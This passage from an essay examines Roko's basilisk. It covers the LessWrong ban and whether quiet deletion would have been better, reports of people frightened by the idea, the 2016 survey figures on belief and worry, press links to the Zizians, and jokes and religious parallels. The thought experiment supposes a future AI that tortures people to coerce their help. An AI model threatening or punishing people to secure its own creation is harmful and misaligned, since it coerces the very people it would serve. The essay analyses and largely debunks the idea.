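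There is still a case for a short ban. One LessWrong commenter compared a new idea to a species that reaches an island before its predators do, since good counterarguments take time to work out. On this view, Yudkowsky could have taken the post down for a week and then put it back with a reply attached. The comparison doesn't justify a ban of five years, during which the moderators kept removing counterarguments.

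### Whether a quiet deletion would have been better

Bensinger judged in 2015 that the ban was a bad strategy whether or not the danger was real. If someone might plausibly have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. A continuing ban was also a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards if the argument couldn't be repaired. The first objection is to the scolding, so it leaves open whether Yudkowsky should have removed the post without comment.

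Bostrom remarks that in many cases "the best response is no response", which means carrying on as though no hazard existed. A commenter under Bensinger's post connected this idea with the Streisand effect, but Bostrom gives other reasons: the benefits of information may far outweigh its costs, and ignorance has dangers of its own. Both reasons apply only weakly to the basilisk, which had little benefit, if any, and his warning about clumsy suppression is more relevant.

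Another commenter there defended censorship in general on the grounds that nobody hears about it when it works. Perhaps it succeeds 99 percent of the time and the basilisk belongs to the other 1 percent. The commenter cited a Reddit technology forum where a bot removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. This is a good reply to people who think the basilisk proves that censorship always fails, but it supports only moderation that nobody sees. As the commenter acknowledged, people do notice when a whole post disappears after many have read it.

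Yudkowsky later came to much the same view. He conceded on LessWrong that he had botched the attempt and should have privately asked Roko to take the post down, without commenting or explaining anything. Roko replied that he would have done it.

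## Who was frightened, and the joke that readers are doomed

When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post for damaging "at least some readers", he didn't name them or say how many there were. The best-known case, a person at SIAI who had nightmares about the scenario, predates the post. Roko was an intern there that summer, and people at SIAI were already discussing something like the basilisk, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. The public account of the nightmares comes from Roko rather than the person who had them.

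Roko is the clearest named case of someone who was frightened. On 9 December 2010 he returned to LessWrong under a new username and wrote, in a thread about research careers, that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He meant more than the basilisk, since he also wished he had never followed the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits, which led him to think about superhuman AI. He wrote that his mind had found tools for doing itself great harm in a moment of inattention. He gave a probability of something like 1 in 500 but didn't say exactly what it referred to.

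This regret fits his original post better than it fits the knowledge premise. In the post, donors were in danger because they knew about existential risk. Roko would have begun learning about that risk with the first link, before he had thought of any punishment.

The other reports come from readers who emailed RationalWiki. David Gerard, the editor who started the site's article on the basilisk, recalled that they were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly. He wrote the article because he couldn't keep answering people one at a time, and he said the emails then stopped. The counterarguments may have calmed people down, or they may have read the article instead of writing to him.

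People can understandably fear an idea they reject. A LessWrong user described a milder case, which came from reading the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The user had always thought the probability of hell was ludicrously small, but it seemed to rise with every page of good prose.

These reports show that a few people suffered, but not how common it was, since people who read about the basilisk and felt fine had little reason to email the wiki. The people affected were also unusual. RationalWiki's editors noticed that many of them regarded a simulated copy of themselves as themselves, and some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. A newcomer who has merely heard of the basilisk is unlikely to share these fears about simulation.

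According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, Gwern Branwen, a prolific LessWrong user, thought only a few people there took the basilisk seriously. Another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed it and that a larger group avoided it as a precaution because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. Some people outside the site did take it seriously. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of SIAI, told fellow members of an anti-democratic online movement that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

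David Auerbach's 2014 article in *Slate* suggested that belief in the basilisk might be related to autism. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger complained that Auerbach had not addressed how many LessWrong users, if any, believed in it. A count of believers followed eight months later.

### The 2016 survey

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey was open to anyone connected with the site, including the many people who had moved to other blogs. It drew 3,083 self-selected participants, not all of whom answered every question. Only about 13 percent of those who answered a question about their reading still read LessWrong regularly. The organizer gave the basilisk a whole section, reasoning that one or two questions would only feed speculation.

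Of the people who answered, 1,521 knew the argument and another 158 had heard of it without knowing what it was. When asked where they had read it, 323 picked Roko's post on LessWrong, slightly more than picked RationalWiki. Since the post was taken down within hours, many of the 323 presumably read a copy.

When asked whether the argument was correct, 1,055 people (71.8 percent) said no, 75 (5.1 percent) said yes, and 339 (23.1 percent) said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons.

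The organizer had expected a couple of percent at most and was wary of the 75, who made up 5 percent. Eight of them had said earlier in the survey that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Some of the others may have been joking. The community calls this kind of noise the "lizardman constant", after a poll in which about 4 percent of Americans agreed that lizard people control society, and 5 percent is barely higher. The organizer regretted not asking, as a control, whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. The survey did ask about an invented blog and an invented story, to catch people who claim to have read everything. Seven people said they had read all of the invented story, and only one of them was among the 75. So there is little sign of mass trolling, though someone could joke about the basilisk and still answer truthfully about their reading.

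The count could also be too low, because a frightened person might have skipped the section or claimed never to have heard of the basilisk. Skipping seems to have been rare, since only eight people left the opening question blank and then answered the next section. But the survey couldn't reach the people it would be most useful to count, those who were avoiding the whole subject.

When asked whether "basilisk-like thought experiments" are dangerous, 809 people (53.4 percent) said no. This was the nearest question to whether hearing about the basilisk is enough to endanger someone, which nobody was asked directly. Among those who said yes, the largest group (253 people) thought the danger was that everyone involved looks foolish. In total, 199 people (13.2 percent) saw a danger from decision theory, either alone or combined with a social danger.

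Only about 36 of the 75 people who called Roko's argument correct were in that group of 199. The rest, roughly half, didn't think that ideas like it were dangerous for decision-theoretic reasons. That is odd if they understood the argument, and it is another reason not to rely on the figure of 75. The other 163 or so people in the group of 199 hadn't given Roko's argument an unqualified yes but thought something of the kind might be dangerous, which is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2014.

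### How long people worried

Of the respondents, 331 (20.6 percent) had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of these added that they worry about everything. The question's wording covered even a second of unease. When a separate question asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people reported at least a few seconds, so hundreds must have reported some worry while denying any anxiety.

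| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of those who had worried |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 237 | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 8.5% |
| A week or a month | 17 | 2.1% |
| More than a month | 8 | 1.0% |

Of the 804 people who had worried, 711, or 88 percent, did so for no more than an hour. The organizer put the figure at 93.8 percent by mistakenly including the 714 people who had never worried. The correction nearly doubles the share of worriers who went on for longer than an hour, from about 6 percent to about 12 percent, though that is still only 93 people.

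At the time of the survey, 89 people (5.5 percent) were worrying about the basilisk. The organizer pointed out that they had just read a page consisting largely of the words "basilisk" and "worry". Only 13 people had ever worried for a month or more, so most of the 89 were probably worrying only briefly, and the questionnaire may have prompted it.

RationalWiki's editors quote the question about ever having felt anxiety and conclude that there was "non-negligible ongoing concern" six years after the post. They rightly warn that the sample was self-selected. But that question can't measure ongoing concern because it also counts people whose anxiety has passed. The 5.5 percent figure is a better measure.

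The survey also asked about mental health. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, which gives Auerbach's suggestion a little support. The increase was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders, and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). This suggests that the distress depended heavily on how prone the reader was to worry. It is also consistent with the advice RationalWiki's editors give frightened readers, that a therapist will probably have seen scrupulosity before. Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of having done wrong, and clinicians often treat it as a form of OCD.

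Some critics suspected that SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, was making money from the fear. Respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely to donate to MIRI as other people, and so were those who had ever worried about it. But the believers gave only about $6,600 in total, or less than $90 each, and the most common gift among people who had worried was $10, while the AI in Roko's argument wanted all of their disposable income. The survey's organizer argued that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worries about AI in general and donates for that reason. The survey couldn't test this, and a single person lying about a large donation could have distorted the totals. Still, the AI in Roko's argument needs people to help *because* of the threat, and these donations give little sign that they do.

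The figures are now ten years old. They describe people who mostly knew the surrounding ideas, so they are a weak guide to how a teenager who learns about the basilisk from a video might react.

### A fear that ran the other way

In 2025, press coverage linked the basilisk to Ziz LaSota, a former member of the Bay Area community around LessWrong. Prosecutors have described her as the leader of a group that they tie to several killings. Christopher Beam (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that she "could not stop thinking about the basilisk". At that time prosecutors had not charged her with carrying out any of the killings, and one of her lawyers said she was wholly innocent of the charges in the case that lawyer was handling.

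Beam quotes LaSota's blog, where she described coming to believe that if she went on trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. This differs from Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who don't help enough, because LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for helping. Her scenario is much closer to the one Yudkowsky raised as an objection in the original thread, which involved an opposing AI. In her version, a person is endangered by persisting and could presumably escape by giving up, however much they had heard.

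Grace Byron (2025) writes in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* that LaSota's followers thought only they could save the world from the basilisk, and that for many people in the wider community it remains "a traumatizing thought experiment". She doesn't name anyone it traumatized, and the survey suggests there were few. The basilisk also doesn't explain the violence very well. Beam thought the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental illness.

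Journalists have picked up the idea too. Evan Ratliff (2025) wrote in his *Wired* article *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* that the group's story had come to seem like a basilisk itself, because anyone who examined it was trapped in its world.

### Why the warning is funny

Most people have encountered the knowledge premise as a joke. *Slate*'s 2014 article opened with a mock warning that reading it might commit you to eternal torment, and a *Business Insider* headline that year warned that just reading about the thought experiment could ruin your life. A June 2014 post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, told first-time readers that it might have put "(a perfect future simulation of) you" in danger.

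These jokes work only if hearing about the basilisk is enough to put someone in danger, so that explaining it plays a prank on the person who asked. They would not be funny under Yudkowsky's requirement of detailed knowledge, because the warning would then be that you will be in terrible danger once you have obtained the source code.

A prank called The Game already had this structure. You lose whenever you think of The Game, and must then announce it, which makes everyone in earshot lose too. Somebody who has never heard of it can't lose. In February 2013 a Twitter user called the basilisk a grown-up version of The Game, and added, "I retweeted so all my friends lost too". Singler also cites a page about The Game in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. But thinking of The Game is losing by definition, while for the basilisk to harm anyone, an AI would have to exist and find some reason to act.

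MetaFilter users saw the joke immediately. One hoped the AI would notice how early they had signed up for a monthly subscription, and another couldn't work out which organization to send money to. Within half an hour, a third had raised the objection about rival AIs.

A writer at the science blog The Last Word on Nothing makes the joke with a different mechanism. She jokes that by telling you about the AI, she has made it more likely to exist, and so made your punishment more likely. If that worked, it would endanger everyone on the AI's list, including people who had never read the blog, so it gives nobody a reason to avoid hearing about the AI.

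Other jokes change what a person must do to become a victim. In November 2014, Yudkowsky joked that future superintelligences simulate people who *talk* about the basilisk and condemn them to an eternity of forum posts about it. His comment was in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), a LessWrong thread about that day's *xkcd* webcomic. Elsewhere in the thread, people proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, and someone replied that it would be more appropriate to give one to anybody who *didn't* donate.

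The comic shows an AI that wants to stay in its box. In the hover text, the cartoonist Randall Munroe claims to be building an AI that will torment "everyone who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". *1450*, a fan-written commentary on explain xkcd, reads this as the same basilisk aimed at the opposite side. Munroe's version illustrates the objection from rival AIs, since nobody can satisfy both machines. It also drops the premise that the basilisk threatens only those who have heard of it, because people who haven't heard of it have also failed to make fun of anyone over it. A commenter on the same page joked that readers who don't understand the description are probably safe and should carry on not bothering, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than most newspaper summaries are.

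Musicians and scriptwriters have been even freer with the idea. Grimes's 2015 music video included a character called "Rococo Basilisk", who was half Marie Antoinette and half victim of an AI that tortures forever. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, looked it up and found that she had used it first, according to The Conversation. A 2018 role-playing sourcebook listed by RationalWiki has a villain who plans to torture the AI's creators and spare the people who opposed it. In June 2026 an AI researcher joked about being kind to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That joke is about politeness rather than knowledge, and someone can be polite to a chatbot without having heard of Roko.

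The mock warning now also appears as a serious description. LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, explains the name by saying that "merely hearing the argument" would supposedly put you at risk, and a photo caption in IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* makes the same claim without the "supposedly". Albert Burneko's version, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), applies to people aware of "even the theoretical possibility", and he adds that it might apply to their descendants too. The jokes can't have started the idea, since commenters were complaining in 2010 that reading the post had made things worse for them, but they do spread it to people who will never see the argument.

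The joke that readers are doomed does most of them no harm. Someone with OCD may have more trouble with it, because a joke warning and a real one use the same words. In the LessWrong thread about the comic, one user asked whether saying "I won't give in because Eliezer says I shouldn't" would protect them from the basilisk and, if not, what they should do. The question could be a joke or a plea for help, and two people answered it seriously.

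### The hunter and the priest

The complaint behind the joke is older than Roko's basilisk. In Annie Dillard's *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), a hunter asks a priest whether he would go to hell if he did not know about God and sin. The priest says no, and the hunter asks, "Then why did you tell me?"

Singler's article treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that doesn't regard itself as religious. She finds it significant that the idea came from a community that set its rationality against religion. The Last Word on Nothing more bluntly calls the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions".

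The comparison works well for the threat of punishment but less well for the priest, who can answer the hunter that he is also offering something good. Under Roko's argument, the listener gains nothing except a chance to avoid the punishment. The hunter's question is also awkward only for a church that excuses the ignorant. Some Christians have held that people who never hear the gospel are lost, in which case the priest had to tell him. Others have held that God gives such people a chance to accept it after death, so the hunter would have faced the same choice eventually.

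The hunter also has better grounds for his complaint than a reader of *Slate* does. He asked the priest, who ought to know, and the priest told him that ignorance would have kept him safe. No AI has told anyone that, and Roko didn't say it in his post.
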